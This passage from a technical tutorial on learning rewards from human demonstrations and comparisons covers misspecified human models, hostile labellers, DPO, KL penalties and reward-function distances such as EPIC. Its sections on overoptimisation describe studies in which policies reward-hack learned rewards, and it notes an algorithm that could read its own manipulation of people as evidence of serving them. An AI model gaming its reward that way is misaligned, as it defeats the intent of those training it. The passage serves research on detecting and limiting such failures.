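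The Bradley–Terry model also explains disagreement between people only by making the rewards closer together. An alternative is to give each answer a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, so that the model can represent an answer that some people love and others hate. If the variation is Gaussian, the probability of preferring the first answer is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = F\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

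where $F$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Comparisons now leave the scale undetermined as well as the constant. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give the same probability, 0.76, as means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10.

Fang and colleagues restore both by adding two labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher threshold $\tau_2$. These amount to rating it bad, normal or good. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal scores of the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds, then

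$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer exceeds the first with 84 percent probability and the second with 50 percent probability. The scores are 1 and 0, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 1. Because this calculation is done separately for each answer, it also removes the unknown constants between prompts.

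On four datasets in which people's preferences diverge, Fang and colleagues report better reward models, and better results when they used those models for training or for selecting answers. Existing preference datasets rarely include anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other reward models or language-model judges. The anchors therefore set the constant and the scale to match another model's scores, including any mistakes.

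## What happens when the model of the human is wrong

The methods so far all assume a rule that turns a person's reward into behaviour. The rule may be that the person acts optimally, is Boltzmann-rational, or follows the maximal causal entropy policy. Even if the rule were right, the data would leave some of the reward undetermined, and in practice the rule is never exactly right. Skalse points out that a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. He also cites a 2021 finding that data from people differ detectably from data generated with the standard rules.

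One response to a wrong model of the human is to learn the model from the same behaviour used to infer the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this cannot work without further assumptions.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Every reward fits every policy, because for any policy $\pi$ there is a possible planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

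Suppose someone always enters room A in the three-room example. These explanations all fit:

| What the person does | Rewards of A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Picks the room with the highest reward | 2, 1, 0 |
| Picks the room with the lowest reward | −2, −1, 0 |
| Enters A whatever the rewards are | 0, 0, 0 |

Observing the person in more environments reduces some kinds of ambiguity, but it may not reduce this one, because each planner can still match the behaviour in every new environment. Comparisons have the same problem, because giving an answer is also an action. Someone who picks B over C could be trying to name the worse room.

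Without an assumption about the planner, a robot cannot choose a policy that is sure to avoid a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which says that for any policy, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. If the rooms' rewards can be anything between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2. The most cautious policy, picking a room at random, still loses 4/3 on average if one room is worth 1 and the other two are worth −1.

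Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy. A program for any explanation therefore needs only a few more lines to become a program for the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
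2. A few lines also turn a program for the policy into the explanation "does this whatever the reward is", with a reward of zero. This empty explanation is therefore among the simplest.
3. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to contain the size of each such effect.

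The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative evidence, such as disagreements between cultures and individuals about what is rational. But even without this conjecture, we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of the true reward and another in the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the program gets barely any longer.

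The argument depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the reasonable explanation is a single character and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only those in which the conversions above are short, an assumption that seems fair for any language people actually use. They also find that measures that count running time as well as program length do not solve the problem.

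### Assumptions that rule out the bad explanations

Reward inference is still possible, but some of the information must come from outside the behaviour, in what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. People make such assumptions whenever they judge that someone has made a mistake, and their judgements often agree. Boltzmann rationality is also a normative assumption. It excludes the second and third rows of the table, but it treats mistakes as random, whereas many human mistakes are systematic.

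A weaker assumption is that we know what people want in some situations. For example, we could pay people according to their score in a game, watch how they play, and assume that they plan the same way elsewhere. Someone who enters A whatever the rewards are would not change rooms when we change the payments, and someone who seeks the lowest reward would lose money on purpose. If players change rooms when the payments change and don't lose money on purpose, we can rule out both explanations. We cannot confirm from the data that the players wanted the money, or that they plan similarly when nobody pays them, but these are much milder assumptions than perfect or randomly imperfect rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention a promising attempt in which a flexible planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

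Another option is to look at how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may want Bob to win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better cards. If we could read her decision procedure and saw that it used only the cards, the first explanation would be more likely. For a human Alice, we would first have to know what the parts of the procedure mean, which is itself a hard problem.

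The choice of planner also determines what counts as manipulation. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, the purchase could mean either that they wanted the product or that the advertisement made them act against their own reward. An algorithm that always assumes rational choice will infer that they wanted it, and so will treat its own success at manipulating people as evidence that it serves them well.

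### Which errors are harmless

Most algorithms fix the planner in advance, which avoids the extreme explanations, but the chosen planner will be wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2022) examine which errors matter in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an algorithm assumes the demonstrator follows the rule $f$, but the demonstrator follows $g$. With unlimited data, the algorithm finds a reward $R_h$ satisfying $f(R_h) = g(R_\star)$, where $R_\star$ is the intended reward. The assumed rule is *robust* to the real one if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R_\star$.

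Skalse and Abate use two definitions of "equivalent" rewards. The weaker definition requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed rule | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the ranking is not recoverable even without errors |
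| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximal causal entropy | A wrong weight on entropy, and others with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann rule therefore tolerates fairly large errors in the model of the human if we only need the optimal policy. Suppose someone enters the three rooms with probabilities 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24. A Boltzmann-rational person with the intended reward would not choose with these probabilities at any $\beta$, but the algorithm still ranks A highest. With $\beta = 1$ and C set to zero, it learns rewards of 0.73, 0.08 and 0. However, the learned reward can misrank other policies. Under the intended reward, always entering B is worth 1, while entering A 40 percent of the time and C otherwise is worth 0.8. Under the learned reward, the order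 is reversed, with B worth 0.08 and the mixture 0.29.

The condition in the table fails if people's most common choice is a mistake. If most people enter B because its door is nearest, the algorithm will infer that B is best, and more data will strengthen that inference.

### Small errors with large effects

None of the three rules is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker definition. Skalse and Abate prove this about the discount rate for any rule whose behaviour is unaffected by potential shaping, and about the transition probabilities for any rule whose behaviour is unaffected by $S'$-redistribution, except in the trivial case of environments where actions make no difference.

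Shaping explains why the discount matters. Suppose the right door earns 1 and ends the episode, while the left door earns nothing and leads to a corridor, from which the person leaves one step later, also for nothing. The person discounts at 0.9, but the algorithm assumes 0.91. If we give the corridor a potential of 200, shaping with the assumed discount changes the reward for going left to $0.91 \times 200 = 182$ and the reward for leaving the corridor to −200. The algorithm believes that these cancel, so the shaped reward fits the demonstrations perfectly. But with the person's own discount, going left is worth

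$$182 - 0.9 \times 200 = 2,$$

which is more than the 1 for going right. Training the policy with the assumed discount avoids the problem here, but the theorem implies that for other intended rewards this choice fails too.

A wrong model of the environment has the same effect. If the algorithm assumes the wrong probability of a wet floor, it can accept the extreme rewards from the earlier example, because they have the right average at the assumed probability but not at the true one.

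These are worst cases. The algorithm could have learned a reward of 1 for the right door, which fits equally well, and a method that penalises large rewards would have done so. Prior knowledge can also remove the problem. Skalse and Abate note that if we know that only one transition has a reward, the discount no longer affects which policies are optimal, so a wrong discount does no harm. They also expected that a nearly correct discount would usually lead to nearly correct policies, but their definitions could not express degrees of error.

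Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced equivalence with a distance between rewards. The distance they use most is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and never exceeds 1. An assumed rule is *ε-robust* to the real one if the learned reward is always within ε of the intended one. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed rule can lead to very large errors in the reward that IRL learns.

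In the two-door example, the learned reward ranks left above right and the intended reward ranks them the opposite way, so the distance between the rewards is 1, even though the discount was wrong by only 0.01. An error of 0.001 could also reverse the ranking if the potential were above 1,000. Smaller errors require larger rewards to reverse the ranking, so limiting the size of rewards gives some protection.

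### Judging by regret

These theorems concern demonstrations, but comparisons also depend on an assumed rule. The Bradley–Terry model, as most methods use it, assumes that people compare the total reward in two fragments. Knox and co-authors have proposed that people instead compare regret, meaning how far each fragment falls short of the best possible behaviour. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the regret of a fragment that starts in state $s$ and ends in state $s'$ is

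$$V_\star(s) - \Bigl(\sum_{\xi} R + V_\star(s')\Bigr).$$

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and an agent is three steps from its goal. One fragment shows a step towards the goal and another shows a step away from it. Both have a total reward of −1, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first fragment has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 2, because the agent wastes one step moving away and another coming back. With $\beta = 1$, a person who judges by regret prefers the first fragment 88 percent of the time.

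This idea fits the Atari experiments in which annotators favoured clips of the agent making progress, even before it scored. But those experiments did not test whether regret predicts the annotators' choices better than total reward does, and a general liking for progress would explain the choices equally well.

If people do judge by regret, fitting the usual total-reward model to their comparisons yields the optimal advantage function rather than their reward function, because the regret formula equals minus the sum of the optimal advantages along the fragment. Like AIRL's $f$, the advantage function may not suit a new environment.

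### People who teach

Demonstrations can also mislead an algorithm when the person is trying to help. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats the person and the robot as players in a game who try to maximise the same reward, which only the person knows. The person may therefore choose actions to teach the robot about the reward as well as to obtain it.

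Suppose a person can give two demonstrations in the three-room example, and room A will sometimes be locked later. Entering A twice earns the most but doesn't show the robot whether B or C is better. Entering A and then B earns one point less, but a robot that understands the lesson will choose B when A is locked. A robot that hasn't had the lesson must guess, and loses half a point on average each time. The lesson therefore raises the total score if A is locked more than twice.

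A robot that is not designed to recognize teaching will misinterpret a demonstration meant to teach it. Under the Boltzmann model, one visit to each room suggests that A and B are equally good, so the robot may enter B even when A, the better room, is open. Conversely, a robot that is designed to treat demonstrations as teaching may interpret an ordinary mistake as deliberate instruction.

### People who are still learning

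People new to a task make mistakes because they do not yet know what they like or what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film recommender whose user tries several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. The paper studies two models of such a person. In both, an observer sees what the person does but not the rewards they receive.

In the first model, the only assumption is that the person's average regret per step approaches zero. The observer can then find the best action by predicting that whatever the person did last is best. When there is only one state, the observer's total regret exceeds the person's by at most 1. But no method can guarantee learning the rest of the reward. Someone who has settled on room A gives no evidence about B and C, so the observer's errors about those rooms may never shrink.

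The second model assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational about their current estimate of the reward, and that this estimate approaches the truth. The observer can then learn the whole reward, up to a constant, by counting how often the person has chosen each action so far and finding the reward that would produce those frequencies. In the one-state case, this is the standard Boltzmann fit, which ignores the person's learning.

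Suppose someone visits the three rooms at random 30 times and then chooses according to the intended reward, in which neighbouring rooms differ by 1. The expected frequencies give inferred reward differences of about 0.74 and 0.51 after 100 visits, and 0.97 and 0.93 after 1,000. The early mistakes have little effect in the long run, but anyone who uses the learned reward after 100 visits will underestimate how much the person cares. The method also requires a known $\beta$, and the person has to keep making Boltzmann-style mistakes after they have finished learning.

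### Careless and hostile labellers

When many people answer comparisons, some may answer at random and a few may deliberately choose the worse option. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each labeller $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and learn these values together with the reward:

$$P_k(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-\alpha_k (R(\xi_1) - R(\xi_2))\bigr)}.$$

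This is the Bradley–Terry model with a separate $\beta$ for each person, except that $\alpha_k$ can be negative. A reliable labeller should get a positive value and a random one a value near zero. A labeller who consistently chooses the worse option should get a negative value, which reverses their answers and makes them useful.

Armstrong and Mindermann's sign problem reappears here. If we reverse the signs of the reward and every trust value, the predicted answers stay the same, so we can't tell which version is right from any number of comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable labellers outnumber hostile ones. They start with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero everywhere, so the first update follows the majority, and the trust values then adjust to match.

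The test used synthetic data, with 200 runs for each group of labellers. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction, meaning that its correlation with the true reward was above 0.5.

| Labellers | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

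If the initial reward is large and random, the trust values adapt to an arbitrary direction before the majority can correct it. If the initial reward is zero, the majority determines the outcome, so three hostile labellers always win. In a larger test with ten labellers, the method found the right direction about 99 percent of the time when reliable labellers outnumbered hostile ones.

Hosseini and colleagues then added the method to PEBBLE, an existing system that trains a policy from comparisons and weights all answers equally. In a simulated task where a robot sweeps an object into a hole, with three reliable labellers and one hostile one, the new method reached about 85 percent success. A policy trained on the true reward reached 100 percent, while ordinary PEBBLE stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious answers, reached about half the new method's success rate, but its designers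 did not intend it for labellers who consistently reverse their answers.

A consistently hostile labeller can be more useful than one who answers at random. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable, two random and one hostile labeller led to a score of 533, compared with 263 when a third random labeller replaced the hostile one. The group with the hostile labeller scored higher in three of the four pairs the researchers compared. A labeller who is hostile only some of the time gets a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so the method mostly ignores their answers.

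These labellers were all programs, and each followed one rule throughout. Real people may be reliable about some things and not others, which a single trust value cannot represent. Drago and colleagues add that treating a refusal to choose as a failure of rationality can discard information about a person's conflicting aims.

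## Training a policy on the inferred reward

Researchers use demonstrations and comparisons to train a policy in one of three ways. They can train the reward and the policy together, as AIRL does with demonstrations and Christiano and colleagues' system does with comparisons. They can learn the reward first, then keep it fixed while training a new policy on it. Or they can fit the policy directly to people's choices, as direct preference optimisation does for language models.

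| | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Human data, an environment to practise in and, with comparisons, usually a person who keeps answering | A policy and the last version of the reward | The last reward may fail to train a new policy |
| Frozen reward | A finished reward and an environment, possibly a new one | A new policy | The policy can exploit errors that no new data correct |
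| No separate reward | Comparisons and a starting policy | A policy | The comparisons may not determine how likely other behaviour should be |

Training the reward and policy jointly is enough if the policy is needed only in the training environment. Switching later to a better learning algorithm, a different network or another environment requires a reward that works without the policy it was trained with.

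### How a small average error can cause a large loss

Reward fitting keeps the average error low on the available data. Policy training then searches for the behaviour with the highest learned reward, whether or not the data cover it. If the learned reward is much too high for behaviour that the data rarely cover, the average error barely changes, but training steers the policy towards that behaviour.

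Fluri and co-authors argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret. In the three-room example, suppose 70 percent of the data concern room A, 29 percent room B and 1 percent room C. The learned reward is correct for A and B, but it gives C a reward of 3 instead of 0. The average error is only $0.01 \times 3 = 0.03$, yet a policy trained on this reward always enters C and has a regret of 2, the largest possible. If only 0.1 percent of the data concerned C, the average error would be 0.003 and the regret would still be 2.

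We can also work out when a small error is safe. Let $D(a)$ be the share of the data that concerns room $a$, $e(a)$ the size of the error there and $\varepsilon$ the average error. The policy picks a room $\hat a$ whose learned reward is at least as high as that of the best room $a_\star$. If the two rooms differ, the errors in them must account for the whole loss:

$$R(a_\star) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; e(a_\star) + e(\hat a) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\min_a D(a)}.$$

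In the example, the bound is $0.03/0.01 = 3$, which allows a regret of 2. If the data covered the rooms equally, the bound would be 0.09. Choosing any wrong room gives a regret of at least 1, so the policy would have to choose A. A small enough error guarantees low regret, but how small it must be depends on the coverage, and no single level works for every coverage.

This calculation assumes a single decision, a policy that optimises perfectly and an average error that we know exactly. In practice, training error comes from a finite sample, so it may be lower than the error on new data from the same source. The problem also remains if we measure accuracy on comparisons. If 1 percent of the comparisons involve C, the learned reward in the example still gets 99 percent of them right.

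The example also assumes that the error in C is positive, whereas an error of −3 would do no harm. But a large environment has many poorly covered options, and optimisation favours whichever has the most inflated reward. If a thousand options have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error is about 3.2 on average. A change of environment can also make errors in the learned reward harmful. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that closely matched the true one on the training transitions but would lead a policy to earn nothing in a modified gridworld.

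### Retraining from scratch

When Ibarz and colleagues froze their learned Atari rewards and trained new agents on them, the agents exploited the rewards in three games. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues looked for the conditions under which such failures occur. They first trained a reward and a policy, the *sampler*, together in a loop like that of Christiano and colleagues. A program answered each comparison by sampling from the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the true reward. The researchers then froze the learned reward, trained a new policy, the *relearner*, on it and scored both policies by the true reward.

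Their main test used HalfCheetah, the simulated running task. Every run had 2,000 comparisons, but the sampler's total training varied, up to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. More training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse, so judging the rewards by the samplers' scores would have ranked the amounts of training in the wrong order.

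The comparison data may explain this result. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so most of the fragments showed good running, while the fragments from 1 million steps covered bad, middling and good behaviour more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward from the 8-million-step run overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a new policy, which starts by moving at random. They did not test this explanation separately.

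A second experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 cells, divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside half, so the sampler rarely supplied fragments from the outside half. A single reward network sometimes gave outside cells a high reward without support from the data. Some relearners using one network did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Every relearner did at least as well as its sampler when it used the average of five networks. The researchers computed the relearners' policies directly from the learned reward, so poor policy training can't explain the failures.

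Averaging helps because networks trained on different resamples of the data tend to make different errors where they have no data. If the errors of five networks are independent, the standard deviation of their average is 45 percent of that of one network. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five share. The ensemble had little effect on the samplers, so testing only the samplers would have missed its benefit.

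Longer practice does not always cause failure. Longer practice did not significantly harm the relearners in a smaller grid where the agent had to reach one corner, although by one measure the learned reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps. The true rewards in all of these tasks were simple. McKinney and colleagues warn that shorter practice and ensembles may not solve the problem at a larger scale.

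### The penalty for departing from the starting model

The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a KL divergence. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr),$$

where a larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to the start. The best policy has a simple form:

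$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\lambda\bigr),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts from its original probability, and the reward raises or lowers it.

We can illustrate the penalty's effect with the earlier example, where the learned reward is (2, 1, 3) and the intended reward is (2, 1, 0). The starting policy enters the rooms with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01.

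| $\lambda$ | KL from the start | Average learned reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.82 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.90 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 |
| 0.2 | 2.61 | 2.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 4.57 | 3.00 | 0.01 |

The learned reward rises in every row, while the intended reward rises slightly and then falls sharply. With a strong penalty, the policy improves by shifting mostly from B to A, and C stays rare because it started rare. Room A begins with 70 times the probability of C, and C overtakes it only when $\lambda$ falls below about 0.24. The penalty therefore protects against errors in behaviour that the starting policy almost never produces, but only if it is strong enough, and the learned reward doesn't show how strong it must be.

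### The measured rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised the learned rewards by reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

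In both cases, the gold reward rose and then fell as the learned reward kept rising. This is called *overoptimisation*, a form of *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, these formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d).$$

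The constants depend on the size of the reward model and its data. The best-of-$n$ formula peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and the improvement falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy leaving the training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the data, so the reward model scores them higher even when the policy writes answers that are far too long. Random noise in the learned reward can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer whose learned reward is 2 above the mean then has an expected true reward 1 above the mean. Half the apparent gain is noise, but a higher learned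 reward still means a better answer on average.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward the policies reached. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty helped less than expected. At any distance from the starting model, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold reward, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

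They found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, based on a simple model in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such answers is, on average, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean when $m$ is large. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, so it can't help a policy find anything better than the best of those. A limit of $K$ on the KL divergence also restricts the gain, which gives

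$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that well-chosen comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit. They conclude that $K$ should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information, while a larger one risks overoptimisation.

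Because of the logarithm, the data limit grows slowly as data is added. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 37 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over this range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57 percent for a straight line in $M$. But plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the result shows that returns diminish sharply but doesn't establish the exact formula. The tests used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of sampled answers, without policy training or human labels.

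### When an accurate reward is slow to learn from

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor basis for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) attributes this to low *reward variance*, meaning that the reward differs little among the answers the current policy is likely to give.

Suppose a policy enters A and B half the time each and almost never enters C. The reward (1, 0.99, −1) ranks the rooms correctly but gives A and B almost the same value, so it barely varies across the rooms the policy enters. The reward (1, −1, 0) has the same range and wrongly ranks C above B, but its first gradient step towards A is 200 times as large, and the policy learns to choose the best room much sooner. Razin and colleagues prove that, however accurate the reward is, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the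 reward's variance under the policy to the power −1/3.

For their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, again with another reward model as the true reward. They made one of the reward models perfectly accurate by compressing the differences in the true reward without changing the order. The language model improved much more slowly with this one than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. Accuracy still matters in longer training, where gains from the learned rewards levelled off sooner than gains from the true reward and sometimes reversed.

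After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the increase in true reward was 0.83. For an average of variance and accuracy, the correlation was 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including the artificial one. Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four public reward models, and no single reward model was best for every language model. This is a problem for benchmarks that give each reward model one score.

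### Policies without a separate reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaces reward fitting and reinforcement learning with a single step of supervised training. The method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, we can rearrange that formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x).$$

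The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. If a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the policy directly to reduce this loss. The scaled log-ratio acts as an implicit reward, so the reward and the policy have the same errors. In the original paper's experiments, DPO performed as well as reinforcement learning or better, but the paper left open whether overoptimisation also occurs with DPO.

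*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs with DPO. The team used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As the penalty weakened and the models moved further from their starting point, quality rose and then fell, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With weak penalties, quality peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. Correcting for the length of the summaries did not prevent the decline. IPO, one of the related methods, was less prone to it.

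Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the DPO loss not determining a unique policy. Suppose one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. With a uniform starting policy, any policy that gives A and B equal probability minimises the DPO loss. The policy could produce A and B half the time each, or it could produce each 1 percent of the time and C the other 98 percent. A separate reward model would also leave C's reward undetermined, but reinforcement learning would then apply the KL penalty to all of the policy's outputs, including C, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the answers people compared. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

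DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead treat training as a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce behaviour that people prefer to the other's. If people prefer room A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, the solution is to enter each room a third of the time, because people do not prefer any other policy to this one on average. The researchers prove that, under standard conditions on the environment, a linear program can solve such games in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. The proof assumes the preferences are correct, so it does not cover a learned preference model's errors about pairs nobody compared.

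### Remedies and their evidence

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes has the most direct support. It corrected exploitation in the original Atari runs, where the frozen rewards later failed. Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate that collecting new labels and retraining the reward model in $k$ equal stages would increase the final gold reward by $b' d \log k$. They assumed that the constants stay the same in every stage and that the distances add across stages, and they did not test the estimate experimentally.

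The comparisons should also use answers similar to those the policy currently writes. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training progressed more slowly and tended to result in reward hacking when the reward model was accurate on answers from a public dataset but less accurate on the policy's own answers.

McKinney and colleagues show that ensembles clearly succeeded in one gridworld. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of ensembles in language models. In the title of one, Eisenstein and colleagues say that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Razin and colleagues suggest that combining several reward models may also make low reward variance less likely, which would speed up training, but they do not test this.

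Another option is *pessimism*, which lowers the reward wherever the data leave it uncertain. If the estimates are 2 ± 0.1 for A and 3 ± 1 for C, subtracting twice the uncertainty leaves 1.8 for A and 1 for C, so the policy enters A rather than C. Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove that a policy trained on an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds. Their guarantee requires the comparisons to cover good behaviour well enough. Pessimism also needs a good estimate of the uncertainty, which an ensemble whose members share errors would not give.

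## Measuring the distance between a learned and an intended reward

The usual way to judge a learned reward is *rollout evaluation*, which means training a policy on the reward and observing its behavior. In the three-room example, a policy trained on the rival reward (2, 0, 1) enters A, as would one trained on the intended reward (2, 1, 0), so the test doesn't detect the difference. If someone then closes A, an agent following the rival reward enters C, the worst room under the intended reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses an example of this kind to argue that researchers should compare reward functions directly.

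Rollout evaluation can also make a good reward look bad if policy training fails, which is why the low Enduro scores were ambiguous. It is slow, too. On one simple task, Gleave and colleagues estimated that training policies on five rewards would take over four hours, while computing a rough version of their distance between every pair of those rewards took 17 seconds.

A direct comparison needs an intended reward to compare with, or a good stand-in for it, which researchers usually have only in benchmarks.

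### Why subtracting the numbers fails

The simplest distance between two rewards is the average difference between their values, but this can be badly misleading about how similarly they rank policies. For example, the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) differ by up to 18 but rank all policies in the same order, while (0.02, 0.01, 0) and (−0.02, −0.01, 0) differ by at most 0.04 but rank them in opposite orders. Potential shaping can also make the distance large, since it can change every reward value without changing which policies are optimal.

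Gleave and colleagues call their distance *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC). It first puts each reward into a canonical form that removes any shaping, then compares the canonical forms by their correlation, which ignores scale.

### The canonical form

The canonical form of a reward $R$ is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr].$$

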